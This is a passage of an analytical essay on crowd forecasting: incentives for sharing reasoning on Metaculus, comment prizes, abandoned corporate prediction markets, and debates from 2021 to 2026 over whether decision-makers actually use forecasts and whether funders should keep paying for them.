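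It is hard to know what would have happened without each person. With 30 forecasters there are more than a billion possible subgroups, although a computer can sample them. A platform can delete someone's forecast and recalculate the average, as *Analysing Individual Contributions to the Metaculus* did. It found that one person could improve or worsen the community's score by 5 to 10% even among more than 100 forecasters, but had trouble identifying when or how people made good contributions. Recalculating the average also can't remove a comment's influence on the forecasters who read it, so the numbers that go into a Shapley value for an insightful comment would be guesses.

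Sempere and Lawsen proposed a simpler rule that adds the forecaster's own Brier score to the crowd's, with weights the organiser chooses, and subtracts the score of a starting forecast. The forecaster can't affect the starting forecast, so it can be left out when comparing choices. With equal weights, sharing in the 80% example then improves the total from 0.29 to 0.1025. The rule still gives forecasters a slight incentive to exaggerate. Someone who believes 80% and is averaged with nine people at 50% does best by entering about 83%, because this raises the average. A bigger drawback is that the organiser has to pay forecasters directly according to the rule. If forecasters compete for a fixed pot instead, they lose the incentive to cooperate, but without a fixed pot a funder can't know in advance how much it will owe.

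Teams are easier to run. If members share a reward for the team's accuracy, they have a reason to explain things to each other, and Foretell already lets people form teams. There is good evidence that working in teams improves accuracy. Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets* describes a study from Tetlock's group in which the most accurate forecasts came from teams of up to 15 people, after an algorithm gave more weight to the more skilled forecasters. But competing teams still have an incentive to hide their reasoning from one another, and outside readers can't check what a team discusses in private. Team members can also talk each other into the same mistake.

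Lifland also listed Aird's idea of showing comments only to people who aren't forecasting, such as question authors, or publishing them after a delay of perhaps two weeks. On a question that stays open for ten weeks, a forecaster in the 80% example would keep the lead of 0.21 for two weeks and then drop to 0.0225, for an average of 0.06. That is nearly three times what they would average by sharing immediately, but far less than by staying silent. The delay also keeps the information from the crowd for two weeks and gives forecasters fewer chances to correct each other or show what they know. It may still be worthwhile for a decision-maker who can read the comments immediately.

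### What organisers tried

Comment prizes were the suggestion that people tested most. Lifland and Yagudin ran their Impactful Forecasting Prize from 4 February to 11 March 2022, paying for written forecasts on important Metaculus questions they had selected. They hoped for 100 entries from 25 people and got 13 from eight, as Lifland and Yagudin (2022) reported in *Impactful Forecasting Prize Results and Reflections*. One entrant recalled submitting four of the 13. They made four awards:

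| Subject of the winning entry | Prize | Change in Lifland's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Whether genetic engineering will raise IQ by at least 10 points by 2050 | $1,500 | 56% to 50% |
| Whether synthetic biological weapons will infect 100 people by 2030 | $1,000 | 41% to 35% |
| When carbon capture will cost under $50 a ton | $800 | Median of 2039 to 2055 |
| How many gene-edited babies will be born by 2030 | $700 | Less weight on very high numbers |

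The entries were better than the organisers expected. The organisers thought people might have either made a serious effort or made none, and that the war in Ukraine had drawn forecasters' attention away. Ryan Beck, who won the top prize, offered another explanation. The organisers had planned to judge entries mainly by how far they changed the judges' forecasts, and Beck thought he had little to add because he already agreed with most of those forecasts.

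Lifland and Yagudin had themselves come to doubt that criterion because it encourages one-sided arguments. The same objection applies to the idea in Lifland's original post of giving prizes for comments that affect other people's forecasts. They switched to three roughly equal criteria: how much the judge's forecast changed, how much firmer it became, and how useful the work would be to later forecasters. Judging took longer than they had planned. The $4,000 bought a few careful studies, which is what Lifland wanted, but it didn't attract anything like a crowd. Beck said the contest finally got him to research a topic he had been interested in for some time.

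Recognition is a cheaper incentive than cash. One of the two comments under Lifland's post came from a forecaster who cared more about upvotes on their Metaculus comments than about their ranking, but Metaculus didn't notify them of upvotes or show a total. They suggested copying the EA Forum's karma system. Someone replied that MetaculusExtras, a separate site, already listed "Most Likes" and an "h-Index".

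Metaculus later added something similar to its site. In November 2023 it introduced medals for comments and ranked commenters by an h-index of upvotes, the largest number *h* such that someone has *h* comments with at least *h* upvotes each. Comments with 9, 7, 4, 4 and 1 upvotes give an h-index of 4. A single comment with 500 upvotes gives an h-index of 1, so this measure also favours many decent contributions over one deep study.

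The new accuracy scores only partly removed the old incentives. Baseline Accuracy compares a forecaster with chance and adds up the results across questions, so it still favours volume. Metaculus described the underlying score as suited to people who like to predict everything. The total also doesn't weight questions by importance. Copying the community forecast still earns a good total, although Metaculus hides that forecast for a while on new questions. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the Peer score compares each prediction with all the others on the same question, so forecasters who help others still lose points. Helping others doesn't reduce a forecaster's Baseline score, but it can lose them a medal, because medals depend on rank, according to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*. Each tournament has its own leaderboard, as Lifland and Aird wanted.

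Some tournaments now pay well for reasoning. In a contest with 21 policy questions, RAND and Metaculus gave the most accurate forecaster $927 and the top commenter $1,600 for 13 comments on factors that could drive the outcomes. The Metaculus Cup set aside prizes for the ten best comments, and Metaculus said a comment could win even if it pointed toward the wrong outcome. When the charity evaluator GiveWell judged comments on forecasts about its grants, three researchers scored each one without seeing the author's name. *Winners of the Forecast With GiveWell Series* reports that they found the comments clear and well reasoned. These results are much better than the brief remarks that the three-comment rule had produced, probably because the organisers paid for quality instead of requiring a set number of comments.

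FutureSearch argued in a 2024 piece that the reasoning is often worth more than the forecast, and that tournaments waste most of it. The author had spent half a day on a single Supreme Court question and was still improving the forecast, but nobody can do that for the 30 to 50 questions in a typical tournament. Even in a Forecasting Research Institute study focused on AI catastrophe, participants spent an average of 55 hours on 38 questions, or less than an hour and a half on each. The author had also hosted public talks by top forecasters, some of whom spent longer preparing a talk than they would spend on a tournament question with a large prize. FutureSearch wanted forecasters to publish their sources, arguments and models, so that readers could change an assumption and see how the forecast changed.

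The company was building a product around this idea, so it had a stake in the argument. But one of its employees added the good point that nobody knows how to combine forecasts without the reasons behind them. If two advisers start from even odds and each reaches 70% on separate evidence, the combined probability should be about 84%, but it should stay at 70% if they read the same report.

A sceptical reader replied that bare numbers are useful for things like weather and elections, and for noticing when opinion shifts. That is true where forecasters have a long record on similar questions. Bare numbers help much less with the AI questions Lifland cared about, and by then he had told the author that AI safety needed deep research on specific topics more than shallow guesses.

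## Whether decision-makers use the forecasts

Lifland's draft only briefly discussed whether decision-makers were willing to use forecasts. He doubted that this was the main bottleneck, though he thought it might become one, and gave Open Philanthropy and Rethink Priorities as examples of organisations that seemed excited about using crowd forecasts.

### The argument over the draft

Lizka thought those two organisations were exceptions, and that most important decision-makers lack either the will or the institutional ability to use forecasts. Lizka asked Lifland to imagine that important people at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) wanted to use Metaculus, and questioned whether a shortage of forecasters or relevant questions would stop them, since they could suggest questions themselves.

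Lifland replied that interested organisations had already asked for forecasts and received ones he wouldn't have trusted (the AI progress tournament and the animal welfare questions). Helping those organisations therefore seemed more urgent to him than getting new ones interested. He added that he might be wrong.

In the CDC case, Lifland thought useful questions would be easier to write than in AI safety, though somebody would still have to find the ones whose answers would change decisions. He expected the crowd to do a bit better than the CDC's models and experts, and perhaps much better on unlikely disasters, but he based this on only a few small tournaments. He expected "slightly decent forecasts on good but not great questions", which wouldn't be enough to change much. Officials would also need to see the reasoning and learn over time to trust the forecasters.

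Lifland also pointed out that institutions often contain rival camps with different worldviews. When a crowd forecast contradicts an official's camp, the official may not change their mind unless the question addresses the real disagreement and they already trust the forecasters. Lifland thus concedes part of Lizka's point. An agency can be willing to commission a forecast even when its leaders are unwilling to change their minds because of it, and better forecasts only partly solve that unwillingness.

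Another commenter objected to Lifland's standard of trust, arguing that for many important decisions every available input is poor, so the best anyone can do is weigh several with different weaknesses and see whether they agree. Combining inputs does reduce error if their errors are independent. Suppose an official has three such estimates of hospital admissions, all unbiased and each typically wrong by 30. Their average is typically wrong by about 17, and adding an equally poor crowd forecast reduces this to 15. But if the forecasters have merely skimmed the same three estimates, as Lifland complained they tended to do, their forecast adds almost nothing. The commenter's argument therefore works best for crowds that have done some work of their own.

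In the final post, Lifland limited his claim to the effective altruism community and acknowledged that "many reasonable people seem to disagree". He also said he would focus on the earlier bottlenecks either way, because he had the most experience with them. That is a good reason to choose a topic, but it isn't evidence about which bottleneck matters most.

The narrower claim is easier to defend. Organisations that have already asked for forecasts are, almost by definition, willing to use them, so their disappointments can't show how common that willingness is. Suppose that five of 100 important institutions would act on a good crowd forecast, and all five have received bad ones. Anyone who studied only those five would conclude that quality was the whole problem. Better forecasts would help the five, but the other 95 would carry on as before unless those successes persuaded them.

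Serving five institutions well could still be very valuable if they make unusually important decisions, as Open Philanthropy does by the standards of effective altruism. But Lizka thought the movement should care about any decision-maker with a large impact, including governments, and one of Lifland's four examples was US pandemic policy. Interest from two organisations within the movement is very weak evidence about whether policymakers would use forecasts for decisions like that.

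### El Paso, Virginia and the CDC

In all three possible successes the post lists, the intended users were public bodies outside effective altruism. This is some evidence that interest in the forecasts extends beyond a few like-minded organisations, but much weaker evidence that the forecasts changed anything.

Lifland cited a *Forbes* article for the claim that the government of El Paso, Texas, found Metaculus's COVID-19 predictions useful. Officials can find a forecast useful because it confirms an existing plan, so this doesn't show that the predictions changed a decision. Metaculus also ran a tournament to support decisions at the Virginia Department of Health. In the draft, Lifland wanted to see a report on how the tournament had affected those decisions, but the final post links to a video presentation instead. COVID-19 forecasts from Metaculus and Good Judgment Open also went to the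 CDC, but Lifland wasn't sure how much they had affected its decisions.

Lifland left two more examples from the draft out of the final post. One was Good Judgment's work for Open Philanthropy. The other was a general sense that Metaculus had led some people to take COVID-19 seriously earlier, though he had trouble finding sources for this.

To show that a forecast changed an agency's decision, we would need to know what the agency planned before it saw the forecast, what it did afterwards and why. If a city had planned 200 extra hospital beds and ordered 300 after reading a forecast, its officials could say whether the forecast was the reason. None of the three examples includes such an account.

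### Companies that dropped their markets

Companies provide a better test of uptake, because many have tried internal prediction markets and then had to decide whether to keep them. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland reviewed this history in October 2021, at about the time Lifland was working on the post, to advise Upstart, an AI lending company considering such a market. Their review, *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, lists more than 25 well-known organisations that had tried one, including Google, Microsoft, Ford and Hewlett-Packard.

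The forecasts were often accurate. At Siemens, an internal market correctly predicted that a software project would miss its deadline, although the usual planning tools suggested it could be met. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) examines markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries. Although these markets had few traders and weak incentives, their average squared error was as much as 25% lower than that of the firms' own experts.

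Most companies nevertheless stopped running markets after a short time. Hewlett-Packard's market seems to have ended when its collaboration with Caltech academics did, and Google's ended after its main advocates left, although the company later started a new one. The markets seem to have depended on a few enthusiasts rather than on managers who needed the prices to do their jobs.

Yagudin and colleagues were much more certain that the markets failed to catch on than about why. Some of their possible explanations match Lifland's bottlenecks. One is that useful questions are hard to write, because they must have a clear answer and concern something that employees know about and management is undecided on. Other possible reasons are that the software was clumsy and few employees had any practice at forecasting.

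Their other explanations concern the people who receive the forecasts. A market might make decisions 20% better without anyone noticing, so managers see the cost but not the benefit. It can also embarrass managers by showing that their predictions are less accurate than they sound. The economist Robin Hanson gives the example of a manager who runs a hiring committee and wants the candidate who is best for their own faction. A market that forecasts which candidate would be best for the company would get in the way. Bets between colleagues also create losers, and someone who has bet that a project will be late has a reason to hope it is.

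The three authors drew different conclusions. Sempere thought that if the markets were as good as advertised, companies would have kept them and others would have copied them. He noted that firms readily adopt statistical systems for forecasting sales and supply chains, so he thought high overheads and poor performance were likelier explanations than office politics. Lifland was less certain. He thought managers might have let the markets lapse because they undermined managers, or because the gains were hard to measure. He advised Upstart to begin with methods that took little time and were unlikely to harm morale, such as the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasoning and then revise. Writing later as elifland, he said he had probably given the abandoned markets less weight than his co-authors had, but still considered them fairly substantial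 evidence.

This history fits Lizka's view better than Lifland's. The firms had accurate forecasts and were willing to run a trial, but most didn't keep using the markets. However, they may have stopped for reasons that don't apply to an outside crowd, which doesn't set colleagues against each other or take up employees' time.

One case suggests that organisations want forecasters' reasoning rather than another number. dschwarz, who was working on FutureSearch, asked why Google DeepMind hired forecasters from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, when it already had Metaculus forecasts on the same topics and a large internal prediction market. dschwarz thought it was for the reasoning that the forecasters could supply. If so, DeepMind was willing to use forecasts, but the ones it had were not good enough, as Lifland would have expected.

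### The 2024 debate and Lifland's doubts

Open Philanthropy made forecasting a separate grantmaking area in 2024. Tereick (2024) wrote in *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* that the programme would try to increase decision-makers' use of forecasting and to fund forecasts that could influence them. Open Philanthropy's earlier grants included about $8 million to ARLIS for two platforms meant for policymakers, $6.3 million to the Forecasting Research Institute and two grants to Metaculus totalling $8.5 million.

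Several commenters under the announcement asked what this had achieved. One, MWStory, asked who read INFER's reports and whether the people choosing its questions understood policymakers' options. Another said that a forecast such as a 26% chance of Putin losing power within two years would often get the response "so what?", because it doesn't cover what would happen to Russia or Ukraine next.

MWStory argued that if forecasts are useful, some of the thousands of organisations whose survival depends on such information should pay for them. Michael Dickens replied that executives might not buy even valuable forecasts. If a forecast would add $10 million to a company's value, an executive who owns 0.1% of the shares would gain $10,000 by commissioning it, but would take all the embarrassment if it showed that the executive was wrong. MWStory asked why the owners, who would get most of the gain,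 weren't paying either. One possible reason is that owners may not know which forecasts their executives failed to buy.

Tereick answered the sceptics on 29 February. He agreed that judgmental forecasting, which relies on people's judgment instead of a statistical model, had been less successful than one might have expected ten years earlier. But he didn't think the lack of a large industry proved it useless, since each organisation might be waiting for another to pay for working out how to do it well. Open Philanthropy had devoted only about 1% of its spending to forecasting, and had made past grants partly to inform its own decisions. He cited the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity, as a success. He said it had changed some people's beliefs, which in turn had changed some career choices and uses of money.

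Lifland joined the discussion on 8 March and was harsher than he had been in 2021. He thought most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants had much lower expected value than its AI safety grants, partly because he expected superintelligent AI soon. He gave it roughly a 15% chance of arriving by about 2027, and his median was in the late 2030s. He also called the publicly visible impact per dollar of Metaculus and INFER underwhelming. He was sceptical that they had enough private influence to make up for this, though he thought it possible.

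Lifland also thought effective altruists overrated superforecasters. He guessed that 30 to 60% of full-time AI safety staff could become superforecasters if they put in the time. Experts may also be better than superforecasters at predictions that require detailed knowledge. For example, deciding on a grant means forecasting what the grantee will achieve, and he expected grantmakers to do this much better.

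He still favoured several kinds of forecasting work, roughly in this order:

- AI tools for forecasting and for reasoning more generally
- forecasts of specific AI dangers by people with expertise in the subject, an excellent forecasting record or ideally both, which could inform AI companies' safety policies
- AI tournaments with large prizes, which he thought might go better now that there was more to predict
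- questions that capture disagreements among people working on AI safety, an area where he found it "kind of wild" that there had been so little success

The last item was a central proposal of the 2021 post, so Lifland still believed that question writing was a bottleneck. But he had also moved toward Lizka's position. He worried that even if AI systems became good at forecasting, they wouldn't persuade people, whose beliefs often depend on status and social circles. He thought this would be hardest to overcome on the most tribal subjects, where changing minds also tends to matter most.

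Part of the disagreement was about the word "forecasting". Lifland meant many people each spending a little time on a question, with little reason to explain themselves. In comments collected on GreaterWrong, he said that adding a number to a piece of research doesn't make it forecasting in this sense, since almost any intellectual task ends in some kind of prediction. He cited a page on forecasting interventions from his blog, Foxy Scout. Tereick disagreed that forecasting had to involve little effort and suggested asking instead whether the reasoning was closely tied to the number. Lifland then asked whether this would include Open Philanthropy's long reports on AI timelines, which took months or years to write.

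How much impact forecasting has had depends on how broadly it is defined. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, guessed in the same thread that forecasts of AI timelines had shifted more altruistic money in recent years than any other research. If he is right, forecasting in the broad sense has been very influential. But many of the best-known timeline forecasts come from a few researchers building detailed models, so their influence is weak evidence that crowds are useful.

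### What Gooen thought forecasts had done

Ozzie Gooen, who builds forecasting tools, agreed with much of Lifland's comment but thought that forecasts from Metaculus, Samotsvety and the prediction market Manifold had been valuable for effective altruists' decisions. Gooen compared them to accounting, which rarely leads to one clear, large decision but keeps an organisation on a better course. He relied heavily on prediction markets, and took Open Philanthropy's continued payments for forecasts on its own questions as a sign that the forecasts helped. He also thought that at least 95% of Manifold, and a lot of Metaculus, wasn't useful at all.

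Lifland said he would love this to be true and would change his mind if he saw a compelling analysis. Gooen's accounting comparison relies on the many small improvements that Lifland had set aside in 2021, which are hard to document. The payments are better evidence than praise because they cost the funder money, but an organisation can keep buying forecasts that only make its staff feel better informed.

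They also disagreed about what a funder should do next. With $50 million to spend, Gooen would start mostly with research into which approaches were promising, while Lifland expected to learn more by trying things. After they recorded a podcast, Gooen listed the value of forecasting as a complex and unresolved question.

Lifland later said that he had probably overstated a few things, and that he wasn't claiming with much confidence that Open Philanthropy's programme shouldn't exist. He also called two of his arguments from the podcast weak. The first was that short AI timelines make forecasting less valuable. This applies to forecasts on other subjects, but forecasts about AI might become more useful as the important decisions get closer. In the second, he had compared forecasting with simply waiting to see what happens, and had neglected that thinking events through in advance helps people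 understand them better when they come.

### The 2026 dispute over funding

Marcus Abramovitch, formerly the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, said in the 2024 thread that he was writing up his objections. He published them in 2026 as *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. By his estimate, effective altruists had put close to $100 million into forecasting, and it was still receiving tens of millions a year. He knew of no case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision that was comparable to getting hens out of cages or to the roughly 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity. He argued that if forecasts were so useful, funders would be paying teams to answer important questions instead of funding more platforms. He thought the funding continued because forecasting was fun and had become part of the community's culture.

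Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that the institute's closest peers were think tanks and public data projects, whose benefits are spread out and hard to measure. He shared many of the concerns and was unsure whether the research would be useful enough, but gave examples of influence beyond any in Lifland's post.

| Rosenberg's example | What it is evidence of | What remains unknown |
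|---|---|---|
| The International AI Safety Report and other reports for policymakers cite the institute's research | Citation | Whether any reader acted differently |
| The institute briefed the Congressional Budget Office and a UK government department, and its test of AI forecasting drew interest from senior US national security officials | Attention | What the officials did next |
| The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly inspired a call for proposals for better AI benchmarks | A changed decision, at least in part | Whether the funder would have issued the call anyway |
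| The institute informed AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards they need as their models grow more capable | A claimed effect on decisions | Which provisions changed, and how |

The benchmark call is the best public case. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which funded it, told the institute that the tournament had played a role, and cites the tournament in its public write-up. The tournament's forecast that AI would soon max out most existing benchmarks was also a good reason to pay for harder ones. But the forecasts' user was again a funder that already believed in forecasting. According to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute forecasting benchmark*, the institute received $100,000 through a call for benchmarks of AI agents. If this was the call Rosenberg meant, the institute also benefited from the decision it had influenced.

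The scaling policies would matter more, since they affect how companies handle dangerous models. Rosenberg said the institute had shown confidential case studies to its funders. The funders can use these to check the claims, but everyone else has to trust the institute, which has an obvious interest in being believed.

Forecasts can change a decision without improving it. One critic thought that shaping the companies' policies was no achievement, because the policies were poor or the companies ignored them. The critic also thought the superforecasters in the tournament had put the chance of AI causing human extinction far too low, and suspected that such advice could have made the policies worse. Rosenberg answered that the work had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and specialists largely agreed. That agreement makes it less likely that the superforecasters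 pulled the policies away from expert opinion, but both groups could still be wrong.

Another commenter said that Rosenberg's case depended mostly on its examples about AI, so funders should compare the institute with other AI safety projects. Rosenberg broadly agreed. Lifland had made the same comparison in 2024 and found that most of the forecasting grants compared poorly.

Rosenberg's account also supports Lizka's point about institutional ability. Forecasting platforms don't usually include the kinds of experts that policymakers rely on, and officials can't easily cite a platform's forecasts in a government report. The institute therefore recruits such experts and pays them to answer. If Rosenberg is right, a careful forecast on a good question can still be unusable because of who made it, and scoring rules and prizes for anonymous forecasters wouldn't fix that problem.

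Eva, who works on a platform for forecasting social science results, suggested pooling the confidential cases and roughly estimating their value. The organisations interested in forecasts together spend over $100 billion a year, although Eva expected most to do nothing substantive with the results. If forecasts informed 1% of that spending and made it 1% more effective (invented figures), the gain would be $10 million a year. If either percentage were a tenth of a percent instead, the gain would be $1 million, too little to justify tens of millions a year in grants. Abramovitch distrusted estimates that multiply a small percentage by a large sum, and this one depends almost entirely on the percentages. To estimate them, someone would have to ask the organisations what they would have done without the forecasts. Rosenberg publicly offered growth in prominent citations as the measure, but citations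 could rise for years without any organisation changing a decision.
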